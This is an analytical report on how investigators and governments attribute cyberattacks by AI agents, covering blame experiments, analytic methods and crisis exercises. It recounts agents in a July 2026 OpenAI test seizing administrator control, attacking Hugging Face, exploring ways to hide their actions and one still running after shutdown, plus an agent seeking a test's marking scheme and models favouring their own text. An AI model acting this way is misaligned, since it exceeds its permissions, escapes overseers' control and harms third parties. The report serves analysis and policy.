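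Party loyalty can also bias judgements of blame. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* used survey experiments to examine how endorsements from politicians, intelligence agencies and independent organisations affect Americans' confidence in an attribution. It found that respondents were polarised, especially over how much of a threat Russia poses in cyberspace. Some of that polarisation may be what the title calls cheerleading, in which people give the answer that supports their side without fully believing it. Polls may therefore overstate how many people believe Russia is to blame for an attack.

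Employers can have a similar influence without asking anyone to lie. In a 1990s experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of participants the file of a real lawsuit over a road accident, made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and asked them to guess what a judge had awarded. When participants learned their roles before reading the file, plaintiffs guessed about $18,500 more than defendants. When they learned their roles afterwards, the gap was about $7,000. The role had changed how they read the evidence, even though they were paid for accurate guesses.

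An AI company investigating an attack reads its logs as a defendant would, with an interest in blaming outside attackers rather than its own test. If it must admit that the test was responsible, it has an interest in blaming an accident rather than recklessness. A security firm that sells protection against state hackers has the opposite interest.

### Blaming the AI itself

When an AI system does the damage, people can also blame the AI. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies based on a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts. In the second study, about 160 British and American participants each read one of three versions of the story and rated, from 0 to 100, how much blame the user deserved and how much the AI deserved.

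| Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose the hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both | 49 | 73 |

Participants' judgements depended on who had chosen the hacking. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no difference. Participants still judged machines more leniently than people. When the roles were reversed, a human who chose the hacking received 94.

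The other studies added more parties. When the story included a developer that had skipped its safety tests, the developer received 82 for blame and the AI 68. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. Splitting the AI into a language model and a separate tool that carried out its plans also lowered blame for the user, from 50 to 28. An accurate incident report has to distinguish the model from the harness, but if this result holds outside the experiment, that distinction will also lead readers to put less blame on the user for the same actions.

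These studies suggest how the public might argue about blame once investigators have found that an agent chose its own methods. They don't show how people would identify an unknown culprit, because the facts were already settled when participants judged blame.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 199 Americans who acted as jurors in invented cases of unintended harm involving generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping and a loss of data. About 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the blame again among the victim, the user and the company that had deployed the AI. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the shift is calculated.

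A company's runaway test has no outside user, so if blame shifted in the same way, it would have to shift to the victim, perhaps for leaving a password exposed. Participants in the experiment did not judge such a case.

By contrast, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that when a team did something morally wrong, participants held a human member more responsible if the teammate was an AI than if it was another person. The paper attributes this to people seeing the AI as less autonomous. That fits the first row of Carro and Lagnado's table better than the other two. People seem to blame an AI when the story shows it making the decision, but to put more of the blame on the nearest person when the AI looks like a tool.

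### The dispute over the word "rogue"

OpenAI's admission in July 2026 started an argument over whether its agents had "gone rogue". The Korea Times quoted both sides. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said that people had decided to switch off the safeguards, and that describing an agent as acting on its own shifted some of the blame away from the company. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said that, as far as he could tell, the system had done the hack "all by itself", and that he had never seen a language model show as much autonomy in a cyber operation.

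Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case against the word "rogue" in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They argue that an investigation which starts from the model's behaviour risks helping the company defend itself, and they list management decisions instead. On 5 July OpenAI's monitoring revealed that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. The company applied partial fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July, days before the attack on Hugging Face. It confirmed on 20 July that its models were responsible, but did not shut down the research models until 23 July, and on 29 July it found one still running. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) likewise advises reporters not to hype the supposed humanity of machines.

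Those who defend the word point to what the agents did between those decisions. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, the agents divided the labour, and some explored ways to conceal part of what they did. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside reviewers, who wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The logs of one incident can't establish that forecast about future systems.

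The two sides agree on most of the facts. On the available evidence, nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, but the decision to resume the tests was made by someone there. "Rogue" describes the first fact fairly well but leaves out the second. The critics go too far when they write that a model's outputs are simply the result of human decisions. Taken literally, that claim would lead an investigator to look for an OpenAI employee who picked the target, when there probably wasn't one.

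Carro and Lagnado's results partly support the critics. Participants blamed the user much less when the AI chose the crime. But they still blamed the AI less than the developer that had skipped its safety tests. The word "rogue" therefore probably protects a company most when the rest of the account leaves out what its managers did, though the experiment did not test the word.

Calling the agents "rogue" does not always serve the same interest. Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI's Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), a partisan opinion piece, uses the critics' argument to oppose more government authority over AI, while The Nation cites the agents' autonomy to demand it. A company that says its agents went rogue may reduce its blame for one incident but strengthen the case for regulating it.

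### Do experts make the same mistakes?

These biases may affect professional analysts too. Most of the participants were amateurs with nothing at stake, but the doctors and forecasters were not, and both groups made large errors on questions close to their own work. Pischedda and colleagues also cite several studies in which foreign policy elites responded to experiments much as the public did. They had a reason to favour that conclusion because they had surveyed the public, but other researchers ran the studies they cite.

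Studies of fingerprint examiners have produced conflicting evidence on whether context biases experts. In 2006 Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave five experienced examiners each a pair of prints that the same examiner had judged to match about five years earlier. They told the examiners that the prints came from a notorious false match by the FBI. Three now said that the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide and one stood by the original judgement. Two years later Hall and Player gave 70 examiners a poor-quality print with a story about either a murder or a forgery, and the story had no significant effect on their conclusions. The larger study deserves more weight on whether emotion sways experts, but it didn't test the effect of telling examiners which answer to expect, as the smaller one did. An analyst whose minister has already named a culprit is in the same position as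 the five examiners in the smaller study.

The best evidence in favour of experts is a 2014 study in which David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked more than 1,500 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts had made in their ordinary work. The forecasts were accurate and, if anything, too cautious. Analysts can learn from forecasts because most come true or fail within months, but attributions are often never confirmed, so an analyst can repeat the same mistake for a whole career without finding out. Expertise therefore probably helps more with reading logs and recognising tools than with judging intent.

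### When a correction goes too far

An analyst who has read about these biases may overcorrect and make more errors than before. Suppose, with invented figures, that she reviews 100 incidents caused by AI agents, of which 70 were deliberate attacks and 30 were accidents. At first she mistakes 18 accidents for attacks and 7 attacks for accidents, making 25 errors. After a course on the bias towards intention, she demands much stronger evidence of malice. She no longer favours intention as an explanation, but she now mistakes 6 accidents for attacks and 21 attacks for accidents, making 27 errors.

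The investigator has only moved the point at which she calls something deliberate. To reduce both kinds of error, she would need better evidence for telling attacks from accidents, such as the operator's instructions. Calling an accident an attack may lead to retaliation against an innocent party, while calling an attack an accident leaves the attacker free to try again. If states learn that investigators have become more willing to believe in runaway tests, they have more reason to make an attack look like one.

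The analysts who doubted the Cuban refugees in 1962 were too slow to see hostile intent. The OpenAI incidents could make today's investigators too slow as well. After a summer of admitted accidents, an agent that breaks into a power company may look like another test that escaped its intended limits, and an analyst who has just learned to consider base rates may cite the admitted accidents as evidence for that view.

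Distrust of detailed stories can also mislead. The rule about detail applies only when a story is compared with a simpler claim that it includes. "Russia attacked the Olympics and forged a North Korean signature" is less probable than "Russia attacked the Olympics", but not necessarily less probable than "North Korea attacked the Olympics", which it does not include. An analyst who always preferred the shorter explanation would have blamed North Korea.

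## Trials of methods meant to improve analysts' judgement

Intelligence agencies have tried to correct biases like these by giving analysts set procedures. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed for especially difficult cases. US law has required intelligence agencies to use such procedures since 2004, after the failures over the September 2001 attacks and Iraq's weapons, but for years hardly anyone tested whether they worked.

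### The eight steps of ACH

Heuer sets out the method in a chapter called *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. First, a group of people with different backgrounds lists every hypothesis worth considering. Second, the analyst lists the evidence, including her own assumptions and anything she would expect to see but doesn't. Third, she draws a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then works along each row, marking how well that piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. Fourth, she removes evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well and rewords the hypotheses if necessary.

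In the fifth step, the analyst works down the columns and ranks the hypotheses, preferring the one with the least evidence against it. In the sixth, she checks how far her ranking depends on a few clues that might be wrong or planted. In the seventh, she reports how likely each hypothesis is, not just the leading one, and in the eighth she names future events that would change her mind.

Heuer warns against dropping a hypothesis only because nobody has found evidence for it. Before India tested a nuclear weapon in 1998, US agencies had reported no indication that it would do so soon. Heuer thinks the analysts should have asked whether they could expect to see any signs if India was hiding its preparations.

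Suppose an AI agent has shut down a port's cargo system. The table shows an invented matrix with four hypotheses and five clues. Recent versions of ACH use ratings from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The number in brackets is the probability the analyst would give to finding the clue if the hypothesis were true.

| Clue | State | Laboratory accident | Criminals | Terrorists |
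|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demand or claim within ten days | +1 (95%) | +1 (95%) | −2 (20%) | −1 (50%) |
| The agent looked for the marking scheme of a known AI test | −1 (0.5%) | +2 (30%) | −1 (0.5%) | −1 (0.5%) |
| The agent deleted records of what it did | +1 (80%) | −1 (20%) | +1 (80%) | +1 (60%) |
| A security firm links the agent's tools to a state's hackers | +1 (30%) | −1 (10%) | −1 (10%) | −1 (10%) |
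| A second firm, using the same files, reports the same link | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **ACH score** | −1 | −3 | −5 | −4 |
| **Bayes' theorem, from equal priors** | 16% | 81% | 1% | 2% |

### Where the scoring departs from Bayes' theorem

The score in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) adds up only the negative ratings, so it ranks the state as the most likely culprit. A calculation using Bayes' theorem strongly favours a laboratory accident. It leaves out the second firm's report because that report adds nothing to the first.

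Most of the difference comes from the agent's search for the marking scheme. The search fits a laboratory accident 60 times better than it fits any rival explanation, but its +2 is left out of the total because ACH discards support. Heuer discards it because anyone can make a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis. His reason applies only to clues that also fit the rivals, and the search does not. The scale is also coarse, because the state loses one point for failing to explain the search and the laboratory loses the same for the tools, although the tools favour the state by only 3 to 1.

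If the search scored −2 under the state hypothesis, as a defender of ACH might argue it should, the state would score −2 overall and still lead, but only because the matrix counts the tools twice. Without the second firm's report, the state and the laboratory would tie. Double counting would also distort a Bayesian calculation, lowering the laboratory's probability from 81 to 61 per cent, but Bayes' theorem requires the analyst to ask whether the clues are independent, and ACH does not.

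ACH has no step for priors either. Unless the analyst adds a row for them, terrorists and criminals start out equally likely, however rarely terrorists attack ports. If the analyst includes a catch-all hypothesis for unlisted explanations, no clue contradicts it, because nobody has said what it predicts. Its score of zero would rank it above all four named suspects.

Heuer anticipated some of this. He calls the count of minuses a rough ranking and insists that analysts make the decision themselves rather than rely on the matrix to settle it. He also suggests that analysts may sometimes write a probability in each cell, which would give the bracketed figures above. An analyst who merged the duplicate clues and then multiplied the probabilities in each column would be using Bayes' theorem, but the usual training and software rely on the ratings.

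### Trials with analysts and volunteers

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), by Lehner, Adelman and two colleagues, reports one of the first trials. It tested whether ACH stops people from reading new evidence as support for their first guess. The 24 participants, half of them experienced analysts, received the evidence in stages. ACH reduced the bias among the inexperienced participants but not among the analysts, who had shown less of it to begin with. It didn't appear to make people more willing to switch hypotheses. The participants were spread over four conditions, so one or two unusual people could have changed the result.

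Martha Whitesmith (2019) gave participants a more realistic problem, a disguised version of the intelligence on Saddam Hussein's biological and nuclear weapons. The version of ACH then taught to British analysts had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on the influence of the order in which participants read the evidence. *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias* (2020) also describes the experiment.

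A larger trial measured whether analysts reached the right answer. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, studied 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation and randomly chose half to receive ACH training before the task. The others received it afterwards and could solve the task however they liked. All read about a man captured in an invented region with four tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population, the man's answers about 12 attributes such as language and employment, and how common each attribute was in each tribe. If the attributes are independent within a tribe, Bayes' theorem gives a 46 per cent chance that he belonged to the Conda and 31 per cent for the next most likely tribe.

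| | Trained in ACH | Free to choose a method |
|---|---|---|
| Named the most likely tribe correctly | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how informative each clue was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Applied their own scoring rule consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
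| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |

(Some totals are below 25 because not every analyst's written work allowed a judgement.)

The analysts chose the right tribe about a third of the time, with or without ACH, while random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. Their probabilities differed from the correct ones by an average of 26 percentage points in the ACH group and 21 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial therefore gives no sign that ACH improved accuracy and only weak evidence that it did harm. The clearest harm was to the analysts' use of base rates, which ACH doesn't mention.

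Supporters of ACH can object that real cases never come with exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues answer that a method which doesn't help with an easy problem is unlikely to help with a hard one. Their answer is not quite convincing, because Heuer designed ACH to stop analysts from clinging to a favourite hypothesis, and nobody in this task had a reason to favour one tribe. Also, only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting only contradictions. Most counted support too, which was sensible, but it means the trial tested ACH as analysts use it after half a day's training.

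Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used vaguer evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge, in six cases, whether a graffiti suspect belonged to a gang or was a street artist. Each case had a background check with one answer rated "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants with official reliability ratings. Participants had already given the probability they attached to each of these terms, so the researchers could calculate what each person should have concluded from his or her own figures.

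The ACH group came no closer to those conclusions than the control group. Both groups were far too cautious, ending on average 13 percentage points away from even odds when their own figures implied 33. Participants also judged pairs of cases that differed only in which answer the evidence favoured. The ACH group contradicted itself slightly more on these pairs, by 22 points against the control group's 18, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Participants using ACH also gave an informant who was right only half the time about 30 per cent of the weight of a perfectly reliable one, so three such informants could nearly cancel out one excellent one.

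The double counting in the port example also happens in practice. In an experiment reported in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020), people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. The tendency grew stronger when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. In the same experiment, taking people through the parts of Bayes' theorem didn't improve accuracy either, perhaps because even a correct theorem can be hard to use well from a form.

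Most analysts may also lack the confirmation bias that ACH is meant to reduce. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies. In the first, with 161 staff and students at a British university, the standard ACH layout did not reduce confirmation bias, but putting the hypotheses in rows instead of columns did. In the second, most of the 62 Dutch military analysts showed no such bias. Changing the layout is easy, so agencies could try it before anyone repeats the experiment.

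### Does a matrix make reasoning easier to check?

Defenders of ACH can accept most of these results and still recommend it. Heuer argued that a matrix records how an analyst reached her conclusion, and that colleagues who disagree can find the exact cell they disagree about. He never promised that the method would produce the right answer. When an attribution may lead to sanctions or a military response, a record of the reasoning is valuable even if the method makes the analyst no more accurate.

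The trial with 50 analysts gives this defence some support. Those using ACH were much more likely to check what their conclusions depended on, and better at recognising which clues were informative. Their ratings of the clues' usefulness correlated at 0.68 with the true values, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But among analysts using ACH, those who rated the clues well were hardly more accurate in their final probabilities than those who rated them badly.

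Other results from the trial count against the defence. Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix, so a reviewer auditing those matrices would have checked reasoning the analysts hadn't followed. None of the 16 control analysts whose work allowed the comparison had this mismatch. Sixteen of the 25 control analysts drew a matrix without being told to, so people can produce a written record without the rest of ACH.

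ACH doesn't define "inconsistent", so its ratings are ambiguous. One analyst may use −2 for any evidence that fits a hypothesis poorly, and another only for evidence that almost contradicts it. They can agree about every clue at the port and still rank the suspects differently. Someone comparing their matrices would see where the numbers differ, but might wrongly conclude that the analysts disagreed about the facts.

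Dhami and colleagues summarise a separate trial with 191 law students. Only about a third of those trained in ACH reported using the matrix, and they rated its helpfulness at 57 out of 100 on average. The trained students judged the suspect no differently from a control group that had only read about cognitive bias. None of these trials tested whether a reviewer finds more mistakes with an ACH matrix than with a well-written argument, which is the comparison most relevant to the defence.

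### Averaging and correcting probabilities

Simple arithmetic made the 50 analysts' answers much more accurate. Most had given the four tribes probabilities that added up to well over 100 per cent. For example, probabilities of 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent add up to 120 per cent, and dividing each by 1.2 gives 17, 25, 33 and 25 per cent. This correction reduced the analysts' average error from 23 percentage points to 13.

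A slightly different correction, which changes the probabilities as little as possible, cut the error to 15 points, 35 per cent below the original. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9 points, 61 per cent below the original. Averaging the answers of just two or three people gave most of the benefit.

Part of these gains came from the arithmetic of averaging, which reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount. Random guesses about four suspects average out near 25 per cent each, which is seldom badly wrong. But averaging more analysts' answers also improved the ranking of the tribes, while averaging random answers did not. This suggests that the analysts had some real knowledge that their individual mistakes had obscured.

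Correcting the total of an analyst's probabilities never changes which suspect ranks first, so it can't fix a wrong choice of culprit. Averaging several analysts' probabilities can, but only if the analysts make different mistakes. Three analysts who have read the same security firm's report may all believe the same forged clue. Analysts should therefore write down their probabilities before they discuss the case, and preferably before they hear which culprit their minister suspects.

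### Training and scored forecasts

Short courses in probability have a better record than ACH. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment in which intelligence analysts gave probabilities for two alternatives and then chose between them. Only 53 per cent made choices that matched their probabilities in all eight problems. After brief training, in which they drew trees showing how many cases out of a given number fit each description, 83 per cent did. The test measured consistency rather than accuracy, but it is hard to help analysts in other ways if their decisions contradict their own probabilities.

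Evidence about accuracy comes from a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, in which thousands of people estimated the probability of political events. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events over two years and found, surprisingly, that people who did well at first tended to keep doing well. By contrast, in an older study of forecasts made in 1988, experts often struggled to beat simple statistical rules or even chance.

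The organisers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. If an event occurs, a forecast of 70 per cent scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, while a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that a training module lasting less than an hour improved these scores by 6 to 11 per cent over four years of tournaments. An improvement of 10 per cent would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.18. That is modest, but the training was short and the test involved real events.

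The US intelligence agencies also ran a secret prediction market, in which analysts traded on questions like those in their ordinary work. A 2018 study found the market substantially more accurate than conventional reports. Mandel (2019) advises scepticism about the size and cause of this advantage. Reports usually express likelihood in words, so somebody had to estimate the probability each report implied before comparing it with the market, and mistakes in those estimates would make the reports look less accurate than they were.

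Even if nobody ever confirms an attribution, an agency can score predictions that follow from it and can soon be checked. If an analyst thinks a company's test hit the port, she can estimate the probability that the company's logs will contain a matching session, or that the same agent will turn up on another site within three months. Trainers can also set practice cases using AI agents whose builder, operator and instructions they already know. Analysts who score well in practice may still misjudge real attacks, where the culprit may be trying to deceive them, but persistently poor scores would be a reason to doubt their judgement.

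### Red teams

A red team is a group that an organisation appoints to attack its own plans or conclusions. There is little evidence that red teams make conclusions more accurate, and there seems to be no published trial of them in attribution. The idea is still attractive for attribution because somebody has to ask who else could have left the clues.

Dhami and colleagues recommend considering the opposite, a strategy that Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested in 1984. People were less inclined to dismiss evidence they disliked when they imagined how they would have reacted if the same evidence had favoured the other side. In a 2002 experiment with groups of managers and employees, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues found that groups searched for information more evenly when their members really disagreed. Appointing someone to play devil's advocate helped less. An agency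 that wants a useful challenge to a conclusion should therefore look for an analyst who already doubts it before assigning someone to pretend.

### Frameworks for attributing cyberattacks

Investigators of computer intrusions have their own frameworks, which organise evidence and questions without producing probabilities. The Diamond Model, which Sergio Caltagirone, Andrew Pendergast and Christopher Betz published in 2013, describes every intrusion event as an adversary using a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. An analyst who knows one of these four linked features can search for the others. For example, she can use a server's address to look for other victims that the server contacted, then look for more of the intruder's tools on those victims' systems.

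The model distinguishes the operator who carries out an intrusion from the customer who benefits, much as Lin distinguishes the perpetrator from the party ultimately responsible. It has no category for a builder who is neither. An AI model would go under capability, along with any other tool, which could obscure how strongly an unreleased model points to its builder. Linking intrusions through a shared tool is also misleading if the tool is public, as with ARTEX.

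In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan proposed the Q model, which divides attribution into three levels. At the technical level, investigators ask how the intruders got in. At the operational level, they ask what the attack consisted of and who could have mounted it, and at the strategic level, who was responsible and why. Findings at one level should prompt questions at the others. The model also covers how to communicate the result. Rid and Buchanan present attribution as a craft that no checklist can replace, and they think its quality depends on the investigators' skill, the time they have and how careful the intruder was.

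Nobody appears to have tested either framework's accuracy in a controlled trial. Investigators who used one and identified the right culprit might have succeeded without it. A fair trial would give two groups of investigators the same recorded intrusions, whose culprits the organisers already know, and let only one group use the framework. The agents that Balassone and colleagues instructed to imitate hacking groups could supply some of the material, including false flags. Until somebody runs such a trial, the frameworks are useful mainly as lists of questions that an investigator might otherwise forget.

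### AI systems as assistants

Hugging Face used an AI model to piece together an intrusion into its systems, but that does not show that AI improves an analyst's judgement. The nearest large experiment tested forecasting. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people questions about future events and an AI assistant. People who used either of two advanced assistants were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than a control group whose weaker model offered no forecasts.

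The researchers had instructed one of the two advanced assistants to reason like the best human forecasters, and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both assistants helped, with gains of 41 per cent for the first and 29 per cent for the second when the researchers left out one unusual question. People may have benefited mainly from the facts the assistants supplied, or from having to think the question through in conversation. The result is only partly reassuring for attribution, because it suggests that an analyst can find an assistant helpful without noticing that its reasoning is poor.

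The assistant may come from a company that is under suspicion, and nobody may know this at the start of an investigation. If Hugging Face had sent its records to a model on OpenAI's servers in July 2026, it would have given the evidence to the company whose agents had attacked it. A company that learned what investigators knew could adjust its account to match, even without altering the model's answers.

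The model might also be biased. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that language models tended to rate their own summaries above those of other models and people, and that models better at recognising their own text preferred it more strongly. A model may therefore not be neutral about text from its own family, which is often what an investigator needs it to examine, though the study doesn't show that a model would protect its builder from blame.

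Investigators can keep the evidence confidential by running an open-weight model on their own hardware. To check for bias, they can replace the suspects' names with neutral labels, repeat the question with the labels swapped, and see whether the probabilities change. This won't help if the model recognises its builder from the writing style or the server names. Investigators can also ask models from several companies, but these are less independent than they seem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that, on one large set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. A person should therefore still check any log entry or file on which the answer depends.

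### A procedure for an attribution team

The procedure below relies mostly on training, independent judgement, simple arithmetic and scoring, which have the best evidence behind them. It also keeps two parts of ACH, the list of alternatives and the check on critical clues, because both take little effort and analysts often skip the check. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on attributions.

1. Give the analysts an hour's training in probability, with practice on base rates.
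2. Write separate lists of hypotheses for builder, operator and intent. Include an accident and a catch-all.
3. List the clues and their origins, and merge those that come from the same file or informant.
4. Have at least three analysts work alone, by whatever method they prefer, and write down a probability for every hypothesis before they talk. If they use AI assistants, choose models from different companies, and keep the evidence off any suspect's servers.
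5. Scale each analyst's figures to add up to 100 per cent, then average them. Keep the individual figures, because a wide spread is a reason for lower confidence.
6. Ask whoever disagrees most to argue against the average. Work out how it would change if the most important clue were forged, and let the analysts revise their figures alone.
7. Record what each analyst expects to come to light, with a probability and a date, and score the predictions when the date arrives.

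## Crisis exercises and decisions made before the source is known

An attribution team may need weeks to complete such a procedure, but a government under attack has to make some decisions on the first day. The most direct evidence of how officials might make them comes from exercises in which they respond to an invented crisis.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND, a US research organisation, ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each group played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Each run was designed to last two hours and needed no preparation.

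In the first turn, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were reported around the world. Nobody told the players who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators had confirmed that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, and their motive was unknown.

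| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior US officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

The officials included former deputy secretaries, civil servants and some military officers. But two-thirds of the 50 participants were analysts, and only the last run consisted entirely of people with government experience.

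In the first turn, every group discussed who was responsible, because the players thought the best response to one culprit would rule out the best response to another. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists, they might need a broad coalition, preferably including China. If an AI had escaped control, they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

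Attributing an attack to "a rogue AI", unlike attributing it to "China" or "terrorists", leaves open the question of who built the AI. The account of the second turn doesn't identify the builder. If the agents had come from a Chinese laboratory, American officials would have needed its records and engineers. If they had come from an American laboratory, the officials would have had to persuade China that the release was an accident.

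The players also looked for "no-regret" actions, which they would take whoever was responsible. These included hardening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Such actions can still do harm, whoever the attacker is. A needless shutdown, for example, could leave a city without its water controls for a week. In all four runs, players doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of vulnerable machines, and they wanted to know how much their emergency measures would harm the economy and society.

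Players asked for ways to trace an AI agent to its "origin or owner" and to find out whether an attack was accidental or intentional. The first request combines two questions, who built the agent and who operates it. Players also wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, secure communications, backups for essential services, and a back channel to China for discussing a rogue AI. Some suggested partnering with AI laboratories because private companies have most of the expertise, though one of those laboratories might be the source of the attack.

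### Exercises with other scenarios

Attribution seems to have been less prominent in RAND's later exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), from the same series, describes ten runs of a scenario called Viral Uplift with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND's list of main issues includes whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, and what should trigger escalation. It does not include finding the source of the virus. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Early warning is useful whether a virus came from an accident, an attack or an animal, so it resembles the no-regret actions in Robot Insurgency.

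*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. At each session, between 15 and 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards.

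The scenario specified who had built the AI and what kind of operator was using it, so the officials didn't have to identify either. They still spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding, because nobody had agreed in advance when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis. They had no independent way to assess FlowGPT, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. In a real investigation, a government in that position would have a reason to prefer another culprit.

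NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that participants in an exercise about a biological attack disagreed over whether to commit attention and resources to finding the perpetrators as a way to deter future attacks. During an outbreak, investigators may need the same laboratories and staff as doctors.

### What the exercises cannot show

None of these exercises measured whether people can identify a culprit. RAND's designers decided in advance that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the Los Angeles attack, so a player who suspected China in the first turn was wrong but may have reasoned well from what she knew. Smith and colleagues don't report probabilities from the players or compare their beliefs with a correct answer. Every group discussed attribution, but this is less surprising because the facilitators invited them to.

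Four runs are a small sample. If only 47 per cent of such groups would react in a certain way, there would still be a one in twenty chance of seeing that reaction in all four. The organisers chose participants for their experience and interest in AI rather than at random, and they changed the scenario slightly between runs. RAND's own analysts decided from the notes which issues had mattered most.

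The exercises are better evidence of what officials would want to know than of what they would do, because a player who recommends confronting China doesn't have to face the consequences. Organisers could test judgement by secretly varying the culprit between runs, giving out clues one at a time, and asking each player to write down probabilities for builder, operator and intent. Smith and colleagues suggest letting players attribute the attack quickly in future runs, which would show whether faster attribution changes their recommendations.

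### How sure to be before punishing a suspect

Suppose a government has estimated the probability, p, that a suspect is guilty. Let C be the cost of punishing the suspect if it is innocent, and G the cost of sparing it if it is guilty, each measured against making the right choice. Punishing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and sparing has an expected cost of p × G. Punishing is better when

p × G > (1 − p) × C

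which rearranges to

p > C / (C + G)

If punishing the innocent is four times as bad as sparing the guilty, the government should act only when guilt is more than four times as probable as innocence, which puts the threshold at 4/5, or 80 per cent. The government would not punish the state in the hospital case, whose probability of guilt is 62 per cent, or any suspect whose guilt US intelligence analysts describe only as "likely", a term they use for probabilities up to 80 per cent.

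Each action has its own threshold, so the same probability can justify some measures and rule out others. If a missile strike on an innocent country would do 50 times as much harm as failing to strike a guilty one, the threshold is 98 per cent. Asking a company to search its logs is such a small burden that a suspicion of 1 or 2 per cent may be enough. Ministers can't get the ratio of C to G from the evidence, because it depends on how much their government values the lives, alliances and reputation at stake. They will be less tempted to adjust the ratio if they agree on a rough figure before they hear who the suspect is.

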